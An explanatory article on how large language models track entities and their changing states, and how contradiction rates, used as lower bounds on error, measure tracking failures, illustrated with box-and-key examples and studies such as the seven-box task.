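# Entity tracking failures in large language models and their measurement by contradiction rates

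## Entities, updates and contradictions

Entity tracking is the ability to follow the people and things a text describes, and what is true of each, as the text goes on. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need this ability because they write by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and the right next words often depend on where something now is or who now has it. A model that loses track may put one object in two places at once or deny something it asserted a few lines earlier. Researchers measure this failure by counting such contradictions, in part because they can spot a contradiction even when nobody knows the right answer.

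A three-sentence story illustrates the task. Mara puts a key in the red box, leaving the blue box and the green box beside it empty. Tom moves the key to the blue box. Then Mara moves it to the green box. The correct answers to "Where is the key?" after each sentence are "the red box", "the blue box" and "the green box", in that order.

| After sentence | Key | Red box | Blue box | Green box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
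| 1 | in the red box | holds the key | empty | empty |
| 2 | in the blue box | empty | holds the key | empty |
| 3 | in the green box | empty | empty | holds the key |

An entity is a person, object or place that a text introduces and can refer to again, such as Mara, Tom, the key and the boxes. Its state is what is true of it at a given point in the text, such as where it is or who holds it. The world state is the states of all the entities at one point, and each row of the table shows it for the key and the boxes. An update is a change to the world state that the text reports or implies. For example, the story implies that the red box is empty after Tom's move, but no sentence reports it. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, use nearly the same case, a key leaving a box that held nothing else, to illustrate how much a reader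 has to infer.

A doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), uses W₀ for the initial world state and Wᵢ for the world state after the first i sentences. Each new sentence updates the world state, and a question about the present concerns only the latest one. The contents of W depend on the material. In one dataset the thesis describes, the entities are beakers and the state of each beaker is the amount of each coloured liquid in it, while for the key, a location is enough.

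Tracking in this sense depends on two other skills. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, distinguish the three skills using a recipe for mixing eggs, flour and sugar in a bowl to form "a light batter", followed by a warning about lumps in "the final batter". The reader must recognize that the bowl is a new entity, understand that the two phrases about batter refer to the same thing (coreference), and track what happens to the eggs. Only the last is entity tracking proper. A model could correctly identify "it" as the key and still be wrong about which box the key is in. However, *DiscoTrack* (2025), a test of how well models follow whole documents, applies the term "entity tracking" broadly to coreference.

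### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language models. In 1969 Lauri Karttunen, in *Discourse Referents*, asked linguists to consider a device that keeps track of the individuals mentioned in a discourse and what speakers have said about them. Such a device has to recognise when a sentence introduces something new, and it can't do this just by looking for nouns. A speaker can follow "I have a car" with "It is black", but after "I don't have a car", "it" has nothing to refer to. Karttunen used the term "discourse referent" for something that later words can refer back to.

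Hans Kamp and Irene Heim independently turned this into full theories of meaning in the early 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) describes Kamp's version, in which the hearer builds a mental representation made up of discourse referents and the conditions that hold of them. "A farmer chased a donkey" supplies the referents x and y and the conditions farmer(x), donkey(y) and chased(x, y). "He caught it" supplies two more referents that need antecedents. The hearer identifies them with x and y and adds caught(x, y) to the conditions. Heim's version uses the image of a file card for each entity, which Zeevat's *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* traces to historians' card indexes.

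In this picture, each sentence adds to the representation. For the key story, a list that only grows would place the key in the red, blue and green boxes, and those conditions cannot all hold unless each is assigned a time.

Psychologists reached a similar view from experiments on memory. Until the early 1980s, many of them thought of comprehension as storing a representation of the text itself. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, review the evidence for an additional representation, the situation model, which represents the state of affairs that the text describes. In a 1972 study, people who had heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath *them* often believed later that they had heard "beneath *it*". They rarely made that mistake when the turtles rested *beside* the log. Both wordings describe the same scene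 when the turtles are on the log, but different scenes when the turtles are beside it, so the listeners had evidently remembered the scene.

Zwaan and Radvansky also describe how the model changes. A reader builds a model of the current clause and then adds it to the integrated model of everything before. They call this second step updating, whereas in work on entity tracking an update is the change in the story that makes that step necessary.

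Another of their distinctions also applies to machines. A schema is general knowledge about a kind of situation, such as what usually happens in a restaurant, while a situation model represents one particular lunch, on one date, with one companion. Knowing that keys tend to be in pockets and on hooks is part of a schema, and it doesn't help with finding Mara's key. *PragWorld* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025) uses the term local world model for the machine version of a situation model, which in that paper covers the entities in a single conversation and how their states change. More generally, a local world model is a language model's representation of the particular situation described in its current input. Researchers disagree about what a language model would have to do to count as having one.

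### What a language model has to work with

A language model works from the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. The window holds the user's messages, any documents that came with them, and the model's own earlier replies. *LiveMem* (2026), a paper on memory in long-running systems, puts the arrangement in one line:

y ~ p_θ(y | C)

The model draws its next output y from a probability distribution that depends only on C, its representation of what is in the window, and θ, the parameters fixed during training. Once a passage drops out of the window, the model can no longer use its information unless an outside system retrieves the passage and puts it back.

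A database with a field for the key's location would overwrite "red" with "blue" when Tom moves the key, but a language model's context window keeps the sentence that put the key in the red box, alongside the two that made it out of date. The model has to infer from all three where the key is now. If it answers that the key is in the red box, it has given a stale state, which is a state that an update has replaced. In *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, Schuster and Linzen (2022) contrast models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 with Heim's mental files, writing that these models "lack explicit representations of discourse entities".

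Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, find that models gather the relevant information when the question comes, rather than computing something like each entity's current state as they read. An explicit record exists only if it is written out. The model can list where everything is after each sentence, or a program around it can keep such a list, called a ledger, and insert it into the context window, where the model reads it like any other text.

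### When two claims contradict each other

Under the strictest logical definition, two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, found this too narrow to be useful and instead defined contradictory sentences as those extremely unlikely to both be true. In their example, readers take "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" to conflict, even though there could have been two sales.

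For entities whose states change, the definition has to mention time. A contradiction is a pair of claims about the same entity at the same time that cannot both be true, with no reported change that reconciles them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, turn this into a working test for stories that a model writes step by step. A new passage is inconsistent only if all three of these conditions hold:

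1. The starting situation or an earlier passage establishes a fact, either in so many words or by unavoidable implication.
2. The new passage establishes, in the same way, a conflicting claim about the same entity and the same time.
3. The new passage contains no explicit or clearly implied change that reconciles the two.

In the first sentence of the key story, the key is in the red box, and in the second, Tom moves it to the blue box. The two locations don't contradict each other because they belong to different moments and Tom's move connects them. If Tom's sentence were deleted, the story would go straight to Mara taking the key out of the blue box, and all three conditions for a contradiction would hold. The last line is the same in both versions, so nobody can find the contradiction by looking at that line alone.

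Other cases are less clear. Suppose the story skips to the next morning and Mara finds the key in the blue box. Somebody may have moved it overnight. Whether the passage "clearly implies" a move is a matter of judgement, and Chen and colleagues allow a verdict of "uncertain" as well as "consistent" and "inconsistent". It can be just as hard to tell whether two statements are about the same entity. If Mara owns two keys, there can be one in each box. de Marneffe and colleagues assume that matching phrases refer to the same thing unless something in the texts suggests otherwise. Most people read this way, but the assumption will sometimes lead to finding a contradiction where there is none.

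A correction withdraws an earlier claim without moving any object. If the narrator adds "No, sorry, Mara put it back in the red box", the claim about the green box is no longer an established fact, so nothing can conflict with it, and a model should now answer "red". Without such a signal, the two claims still conflict. For example, two news reports may give different death tolls for one explosion only because the later reporter knew more, but de Marneffe and colleagues still count such pairs as contradictions.

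The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Aristotle, distinguishes contradictories from contraries. "The key is in the red box" and "the key is not in the red box" are contradictories because exactly one of them is true. "The key is in the red box" and "the key is in the blue box" are contraries because they cannot both be true but can both be false, for example if the key is in the green box. Most conflicting claims about location are contraries, so a conflict shows that at least one claim is wrong but not whether either is right.

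### What an answer can contradict

In the simplest case, the model's answer contradicts the text it was given. The answer "the red box" contradicts the story after the third sentence, and anyone who has the story can check this.

An answer can also contradict the model's own earlier answer in the same conversation, even if the model was given no text about the entity. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a guessing game in which the model silently chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the model agrees that the object is heavier than an elephant and later that it is lighter than a cat, no object fits. The earlier answer should still be in the context window when the model gives the later one.

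A model can contradict itself when it answers different questions about the same text in separate conversations. For example, a model given the full key story says in one conversation that the key is in the green box, and in another that the green box is empty. The model could not see either answer when it gave the other, so the two would have agreed only if it had read the same situation out of the story both times. This comparison works because the story settles where the key is. In another of Huang and colleagues' games, the model thinks of a whole number from 1 to n, and the experimenters ask in separate trials whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. The model can answer "yes" to 3 in one trial and "yes" to 7 in the next without contradicting itself, since it may have chosen a new number. Its consistency can therefore be checked only statistically. If the model chose a single number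 before the question in each trial, the probabilities of "yes" across all n questions would add up to 1.

Finally, a model that is writing a story can contradict an earlier passage. Chen and colleagues call the facts that a story has established so far its canon. Although the model made these facts up, the rest of the story has to be consistent with them. For example, an injury or a promise from an early scene can limit what may happen many scenes later. This kind of contradiction can occur without anyone asking the model a question, and finding it requires searching the prose.

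An error is an answer that fails to match a known right answer, so finding one requires knowing the right answer, while finding a contradiction requires only two claims. The two overlap where a text settles the question. For example, "the red box" after the third sentence contradicts the story and is also wrong. But a model that answers "the red box" after every sentence never contradicts itself, even though it is wrong from the second sentence on. Agreement among a model's answers is therefore weak evidence that it is tracking anything. Two conflicting answers about the key are stronger evidence that at least one is mistaken, though without the story nobody could tell which. In the guessing game and in a story the model makes up, there may be no mistaken answer to find, because the fault is in combining claims that would be acceptable separately. The object could have been heavier than an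 elephant or lighter than a cat. Chen and colleagues likewise prescribe no correct continuation for their stories, and a story in which the key starts out in the blue box is as good as one in which it starts out in the red.

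## How a contradiction rate is calculated and what it can miss

Two conflicting answers about Mara's key show that at least one of them is wrong. A contradiction rate applies this reasoning to many sets of answers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers constrain one another. "Is the key in the red box?" and "Is the key in the blue box?" qualify, because one key cannot be in both boxes. "Is the key in the red box?" and "Is Tom tall?" do not, because every combination of answers is possible.
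2. Put the questions to the model and collect its answers as one set.
3. Test whether any world state fits all the answers in the set. If none does, the set is contradictory.
4. Repeat this for many stories and divide the number of contradictions by a stated unit, such as the number of sets.

If K out of N sets are contradictory, the contradiction rate per set is C = K/N.

Asking each question in a separate conversation keeps the model from matching its earlier answers. The test in step 3 is easy for the key story because there are only three world states to try. When many constraints interact, a program can test satisfiability instead. When the model writes free prose, a person or another model has to judge whether it contains a contradiction, and the rate must then be corrected for the judge's mistakes.

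### Why the rate is a lower bound on error

Suppose every answer in a set is correct. Then the world state that the story describes fits all of them, so the set is not contradictory. It follows that a contradictory set contains at least one wrong answer. If E is the share of sets with an error in them, then

C ≤ E

and the difference between the two is the share of sets that are consistent but wrong. Nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate C.

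Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the argument in a general form:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here the x's are inputs, f(x) is the model's output for x, P is a relation between the inputs, and Q is a relation that must hold between the correct outputs whenever P holds. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but we can't tell which from the figures alone.

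The bound fails if more than one answer can be correct, as when Mara owns two keys, or if there is no correct answer, as in a guessing game where the model never chose an object.

The bound applies to sets of answers, not to single answers. One mistake can make a set of three answers contradictory, so a contradiction rate of 25% per set implies only that at least about 8% of the individual answers are wrong.

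No other analysis of the same answers can prove more errors than the contradictions do, because each consistent set of answers fits some world state, and without the story nobody can rule out that this state is the true one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove the corresponding result for two models that judge the same pairs of opposite claims.

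### The three-box example

The key is in the green box, and the model answers one yes/no question about each box. Suppose that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. There are eight possible sets of answers:

| Red? | Blue? | Green? | Wrong answers | Share of sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 0 | 72.9% | correct |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 0.9% | consistent but wrong |
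| no | yes | no | 2 | 0.9% | consistent but wrong |
| no | no | no | 1 | 8.1% | contradictory |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 8.1% | contradictory |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 8.1% | contradictory |
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | 0.9% | contradictory |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | 0.1% | contradictory |

All three answers are correct in 72.9% of sets (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Another 1.8% are consistent but wrong, and 25.3% are contradictory. The contradiction rate is therefore close to the 27.1% of sets that contain an error. A single mistake always produces a contradiction here, and errors go undetected only when the model denies the right box and affirms exactly one wrong one.

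Now suppose the model's errors are not independent. In 10% of stories it misses Mara's last move and reports the stale location throughout, answering "no" for red, "yes" for blue and "no" for green. It makes no mistakes in the other stories. Then 10% of sets are wrong and none is contradictory. The contradiction rate would still be zero if the model did this in 15% of stories, which would make 10% of its individual answers wrong, as in the first case.

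The rate therefore detects unstable answers, but not a failure to update when the model's answers are consistent with each other. This is a serious gap in a measure of entity tracking, because an outdated state was once true and so is internally consistent. Asking more questions can narrow the gap. For example, a model contradicts itself if it answers that Mara last put the key in the green box but that the key is now in the blue box. But if the model failed to track Mara's move at all, its answers about the move may be consistent with its answers about the boxes.

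### How many errors stay hidden

Gorbett and colleagues illustrate the gap with two opposite claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both contradicts itself. A model that accepts only the false claim has flipped the pair, which looks the same as a correct verdict to anyone who doesn't know the arithmetic. In their worked example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true one. The contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%, but they don't detect the other four errors.

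In a test of 15 models on five datasets, contradictions in the written answers revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, after correction for the models' general tendency to say "yes". Contradictions miss a larger share of errors when a model has been trained to answer opposite claims consistently, because nearly all of its remaining errors are then pairs of wrong answers that agree with each other. A low contradiction rate is therefore especially weak evidence of accuracy in a model trained to be consistent.

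Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Too Consistent to Detect* when they asked models the same factual question repeatedly. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and all meant the same thing. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. A detection method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The questions were about trivia and science, not stories, but if tracking errors behave the same way, a fall in the contradiction rate from a small model to a large one would overstate the improvement.

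A contradiction check can also miss errors because the experimenter left the relevant claim out of the set being checked. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) kept a ledger of the constraints in force as models worked through scheduling, seating and logic problems. After a repair procedure had dealt with conflicts within the ledger, 98–100% of the remaining errors were answers that violated its constraints, even though the constraints were consistent with each other. Checking the ledger alone would have missed these errors, but comparing the answers with the ledger revealed them.

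### Units and exposure

The same answers can produce very different rates. In the three-box example with independent errors, the rate is 25.3% per set but 6.3% per pair of answers. The rate per pair is lower because each set contains three pairs, and a pair conflicts only when both answers are "yes".

Checking pairs also misses some contradictions. If the model says "no" to all three boxes, any two of its answers are compatible, because the key could be in the remaining box, but all three together are impossible. Such sets make up 8.1% of the total, so checking only pairs would give a contradiction rate of 17.2% instead of 25.3%. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* that larger collections of claims can also be contradictory when every pair is compatible. To locate such a conflict, they look for a minimal unsatisfiable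 subset, a group of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. The three "no" answers, together with the rule that the key is in one of the boxes, form such a group.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of claims, since n claims form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three claims form 3 pairs, and twenty form 190. One misplaced claim among twenty can conflict with all nineteen others, so counting conflicting pairs may record one mistake as nineteen contradictions.

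Another choice is whether to divide by all cases or only by those where the model could have contradicted itself. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A, but the classifier often changed its verdict when they swapped the two. It broke this rule in 18.1% of all pairs, and in 59.6% of the pairs where it had found a contradiction in at least one direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model could lower the first figure by predicting contradictions less often.

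For conversations, a natural unit is the turn, but the researcher then has to decide whether a mistake that the model repeats for ten turns counts once or ten times. Stories have no fixed questions or turns, so researchers may divide by length instead, such as by reporting errors per 10,000 words. Length is only a rough guide to how many chances the model had to make an error, since a page about the weather offers few chances to get an object's location wrong. Researchers can also record the time to the first contradiction. This avoids counting repetitions, but it ignores everything after that contradiction and requires survival estimates to handle stories that end before any contradiction appears.

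All these choices concern exposure, the number of opportunities a model had to contradict itself. Suppose there are n boxes with one question each, and each answer has an independent chance e of being wrong. Then

C = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ − (n − 1)e²(1 − e)ⁿ⁻²

With e at 10%, the contradiction rate per set is 25.3% for three boxes, 43.6% for six and 61.3% for ten, although the model is no less reliable on any single question. The rate also rises with the length of a conversation. If the chance of a first contradiction is 2% at every turn, about 18% of conversations contain one after ten turns and about 64% after fifty. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) raises this as a problem for checking every pair of statements in a document, since the chance of finding at least one inconsistency rises with the number of statements. Two models' contradiction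 rates are therefore comparable only if the models were tested on sets of similar size and conversations of similar length, or if the analysis allows for the difference.

Vague answers give a model fewer chances to contradict itself. "The key is in one of the boxes" is consistent with the key being in any of them, and "I can't tell" makes no claim about where it is. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models reversed questions, such as whether a river is south of a salt flat and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) than with 1,024, partly because on some questions it declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget but made up reasons for a "yes" or a "no" with the larger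 one.

Chen and colleagues note that a model can also keep a story coherent by having little happen in it, so they score meaningful development separately from consistency. For question sets, the simplest safeguard against evasive answers is to report the contradiction rate together with the number of definite answers the model gave.

### A fixed preference for "no"

A model that says "no" to everything gets two of the three box questions right in every story. It also contradicts itself in every story, since the key must be somewhere. With other questions, the same habit can go unnoticed:

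| Pair of questions | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the key in the green box? Does the green box hold the key? | consistent | consistent |
| Is the key in the red box? Is it in the blue box? | consistent | contradictory |
| Is the key outside the red box? Is it outside the blue box? | contradictory | consistent |
| Is the key in the green box? Is it outside the green box? | contradictory | contradictory |

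None of these results depends on whether the model read the story. The model that always answers "no" would appear never to contradict itself if a researcher used only the second pair, and always to contradict itself if the researcher used only the fourth. The lower bound still holds because every contradictory set contains an error, but that error comes from an answering habit and is weak evidence of whether the model followed the key.

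Such habits are common, at least when models answer without reasoning first. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". They turned step-by-step reasoning off or down where they could. Most models favoured one answer regardless of the logic. To keep this from inflating the scores, the researchers scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right and its accuracy on questions where "no" was right. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5.

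A model's preference for one answer can produce a contradiction when a question is reworded. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun gave five models binary questions about legal texts. In English, all five leaned towards "no" when Braun replaced a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", with a yes/no question. Four also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they *disagreed* that the clause was valid, although "no" now meant the opposite. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

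Arcuschin and colleagues designed their count to pick out contradictions of this type. They sampled ten answers to each question in 4,834 reversed pairs. They counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the correct answer to the less accurate question went against the model's general leaning on that topic. The rates ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the smaller reasoning budget to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. These rules exclude occasional slips, so the rates are not comparable with one that includes every conflicting pair of answers.

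A balanced design reveals the preference. In *WorldSense* (2023), Benchekroun, Dervishi and colleagues kept each description fixed and varied the question so that every possible answer was correct equally often. Alongside accuracy, they reported a bias score from −1 (always negative) to 1 (always positive). Llama2-chat answered "FALSE" to more than 80% of the problems that asked whether a statement followed from the description, although only half of the statements were false.

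### Earlier consistency tests

Researchers developed much of this method to study what models "believe" about the real world, where the right answer depends on general knowledge rather than a story. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 phrasings of 38 relations. They checked, for example, whether a model named the same television network after "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on". BERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs of phrasings and was 48.1% accurate. It was more consistent about facts it got right under at least one phrasing than about facts it never got right, so consistency was somewhat related to knowledge. But a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent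 and only 23.1% accurate.

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's answers to different questions were consistent with each other, rather than whether it gave the same answer to paraphrases of one question. They used rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish", and divided the number of broken rules by the number whose conditions the model had accepted. This is the narrower of the two denominators that Li and colleagues had proposed. They also stored the answers outside the model, in an early form of ledger. A solver reversed answers that strongly conflicted with the others, and the system reminded the model of relevant earlier answers when asking a new question. In one example, the model said that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly after a reminder that a swallow is not a fish. Together, the solver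 and the reminders improved consistency and accuracy.

Fluri and colleagues extended the approach to questions whose answers people could not check. They linked it to metamorphic testing, in which software engineers run a program several times and check that the outputs are related in the right way. One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine stronger than any human player. On boards without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position should not change its value. On a scale from −1 to 1, the engine's evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%, so the reported failure rate depends heavily on how large a difference counts as a failure. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores the size of each violation instead. If one event implies another, the score is zero when the forecaster gives the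 implied event at least as high a probability. Otherwise, the score grows with the gap between the two forecasts. Yes/no answers about the location of a key have no such gap to measure, so a set of them either fits some world state or does not.

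## Tests with boxes, rooms and short narratives

A model that gives the same outdated location in every answer never contradicts itself, so detecting its error requires a text whose true world state is known. Researchers usually generate such texts with a program that stores the world state, changes it one update at a time and writes a sentence for each update. The program can then mark any answer right or wrong. As late as 2022, the thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* described the literature as divided over how well language models track entities.

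### The seven-box task

Many later studies build on a test that Kim and Schuster published in 2023. Seven boxes hold up to three objects each, chosen from a list of 100 nouns. The model reads a description of what every box contains, followed by up to twelve operations that put objects into a box, remove them, or move them from one box to another. In one example, the book starts in Box 1, the apple in Box 2 and the brain in Box 4. The operations move the book into Box 2, put a bell into Box 4, and move the bell and the brain into Box 5. The model then has to complete the sentence "Box 2 contains" with the apple and the book. A reply counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and nothing else.

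Recipes and household stories are poor tests of entity tracking because a model can often answer from general knowledge of where eggs and keys end up. Kim and Schuster instead used facts such as a brain being in Box 5, which a model can't infer from general knowledge. They also left out instructions to empty a box, because a model could answer from such an instruction alone.

Each operation affects at most two of the seven boxes, so a model that only repeats the opening description will still be right about many of them. To stop this from inflating the scores, Kim and Schuster reported accuracy separately for boxes whose contents differed from their initial state and boxes whose contents matched it. They also reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box.

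The separate scores showed that most of the models tested were not tracking anything. Two versions of Flan-T5, a small model trained to follow instructions, did well on boxes whose contents matched their initial state and had near-zero accuracy on the rest. GPT-3 also mostly repeated the opening description. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned together with the box. After seven operations on a box, it still gave the full contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. A model that repeats the opening description would have a contradiction rate of zero, even though it gives outdated contents for every changed box.

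Kim and Schuster raised the same objection to an earlier and more optimistic result. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, on two models that processed descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid. The probe recovered the correct state of 75–76% of the beakers. But 62.7% of all the beakers' states were identical to the initial state. Another 24.9% were beakers that had become empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without the preceding text. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in 3.1% of the remaining 12.4%, so nearly all of its success came from beakers that required no tracking. Kim and Schuster judged the result inconclusive because the fault could lie in the set-up as well as in the models.

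Another experiment tested whether GPT-3.5 was merely copying the pattern of the two worked examples in its prompt. When the examples used different objects and wording from the test, accuracy fell only slightly. Instructions that depended on context were harder, such as "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 5", which doesn't name the objects and so requires the model to track the current contents of Box 3. Accuracy on texts with such instructions quickly approached the baseline as the number of operations grew.

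After Kim and Schuster trained T5, a small model related to Flan-T5, on similar items, it answered almost perfectly. When the training texts contained at most two operations each, it was still right more than 45% of the time on longer sequences. The same network without earlier language training mostly learned to answer that a box was empty.

### Did training on computer code matter?

GPT-3 was trained mainly on prose, and GPT-3.5 was also trained on large amounts of computer code. Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained the gap, but OpenAI had published too little about either model for them to be sure. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested the idea on pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained further on code.

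The code versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and DeepSeek (7 billion) consistently beat their base models on boxes affected by at least one operation. The gains were small for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and for Gemma. DeepSeek's code version was trained on 2 trillion tokens of extra code and Llama's on 500 billion, so the amount of code may matter as well as the size of the model. The best score on affected boxes was 64.9%, from a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions. The original Llama with 7 billion parameters scored 97.9% on untouched boxes and 4.3% on affected ones.

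A plausible reason that training on code helps is that programs constantly reassign variables. If a program sets x to 3, later sets it to 5 and then prints it, a model must use the later value to predict the output. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, but Kim and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven because one of the mathematical datasets was about a hundredth the size of the code data.

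These models are all old now, and developers no longer have to choose between training on code and training on prose. The scoring method remains useful, though, because an average over all boxes would have hidden most of the failure.

### How errors enter and spread

A score after the last operation doesn't show when a model went wrong. Yang and Ettinger (2023), in *Can You Follow Me?*, followed the 2023 version of ChatGPT step by step through a game with ten boxes and ten keys. At each step the player opened one box and took one key, and never closed a box or put a key back. The model had to list all 20 facts about which boxes were open and which keys the player had, marking each as true or false.

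With two worked examples and ordinary names for the boxes and keys, ChatGPT got 92% of the individual facts right but only 22% of the complete lists. The 92% is just slightly better than the 90% it would get by copying a correct list from the step before, since each step changes only two of the 20 facts.

Yang and Ettinger tested whether the model failed because the situation itself becomes harder to describe as more boxes open. They left out the early steps and told the model directly what state those steps would have produced. The share of correct lists rose from 22% to 46%, so the number of updates the model had to process accounted for a good part of the failure.

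They then sorted the answers by what happened to each fact between one step and the next. In a *dirty read*, the model repeats an earlier error. In a *hallucinated update*, it changes a correct answer to a wrong one although no step touched that box or key. An *accidentally correct* answer changes from wrong to right, also without such a step. The table shows which of these patterns a contradiction check would find. It also includes missed updates, in which a step changes something but the answer stays the same.

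| Pattern | Earlier answer | Change reported in between | Later answer | Do the two answers conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct update | right | yes | right | no |
| Missed update | right | yes | stale | only when compared with the text |
| Dirty read | wrong | no | the same wrong answer | no |
| Hallucinated update | right | no | wrong | yes |
| Accidentally correct | wrong | no | right | yes |

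Suppose ChatGPT lists Box 4 as closed after the third step and open after the fourth, although the fourth step involved only Box 7. The two answers conflict because a box stays as it is unless something changes it. If the model keeps listing Box 4 as open, each repetition is a dirty read and agrees with the answer before it. Comparing successive answers therefore shows when such an error begins but not how long it lasts.

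ChatGPT's errors increased over successive steps, mainly on facts that the latest step hadn't changed. Hallucinated updates and dirty reads both rose rapidly, and a contradiction count would have included the hallucinated updates but missed the dirty reads. Accidentally correct answers also became more common, especially when the instructions reversed the usual meaning of "true" and "false". These answers raise both the accuracy score and the contradiction count. The contradiction count is the better guide in this case, because a model that switches to the right answer for no reason isn't tracking the box. Yang and Ettinger caution that with only two possible values, some repeated errors will also be coincidences.

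### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron objected in August 2026 that following seven numbered boxes through twelve operations is more like running a program than reading a story, and that most people would want pen and paper for it. They added that earlier studies had not measured how well people track entities. People may not do this perfectly, because psychologists have found that readers often settle for "good-enough" comprehension, a shallow interpretation that serves the purpose at hand, instead of building a detailed situation model.

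Their stories describe somebody tidying a room. In one, Mia puts a pen in a small box, notices a coin in a drawer, and moves the coin to a basket. There she finds a wallet, which she puts in the box with the pen. The question is where the coin is. The stories come in five levels of complexity:

| Level | What the reader has to follow |
|---|---|
| 1 | one object in one place |
| 2 | one object that moves between two places |
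| 3 | two objects and three places |
| 4 | three objects and three places, with interleaved moves |
| 5 | four objects and four places (models only) |

Each level has explicit and implicit questions. An explicit question asks the person or model to state the location. An implicit question offers two continuations. For example, after Emma has moved a wallet from a bag to a box, she picks it up from the box in one continuation and from the bag in the other. People chose between the two, while for models the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to each. This comparison works even for a model that has never learned to answer questions.

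The human participants were 48 native English speakers, who had at most 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to read and answer the question. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task from that task's analysis, which left 41 people for the explicit questions and 43 for the implicit ones. From level 1 to level 4, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on explicit questions and from 89.0% to 76.0% on implicit ones. Each additional level reduced the odds of a correct answer by about a third.

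More complex stories are also longer, so people might have forgotten what came early. To check, the researchers asked about different objects within stories of the same complexity level. How recently the object had appeared made no significant difference, and the effect of complexity remained, so the difficulty apparently came from the number of things to follow.

Small language models showed a similar weakness, which disappeared at larger sizes. Across the Pythia family of open models, accuracy on implicit questions rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report that Pythia reached human level at 410 million parameters, far below the size at which Kim and colleagues had found reliable tracking. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), stayed near 100% at every level on both kinds of question.

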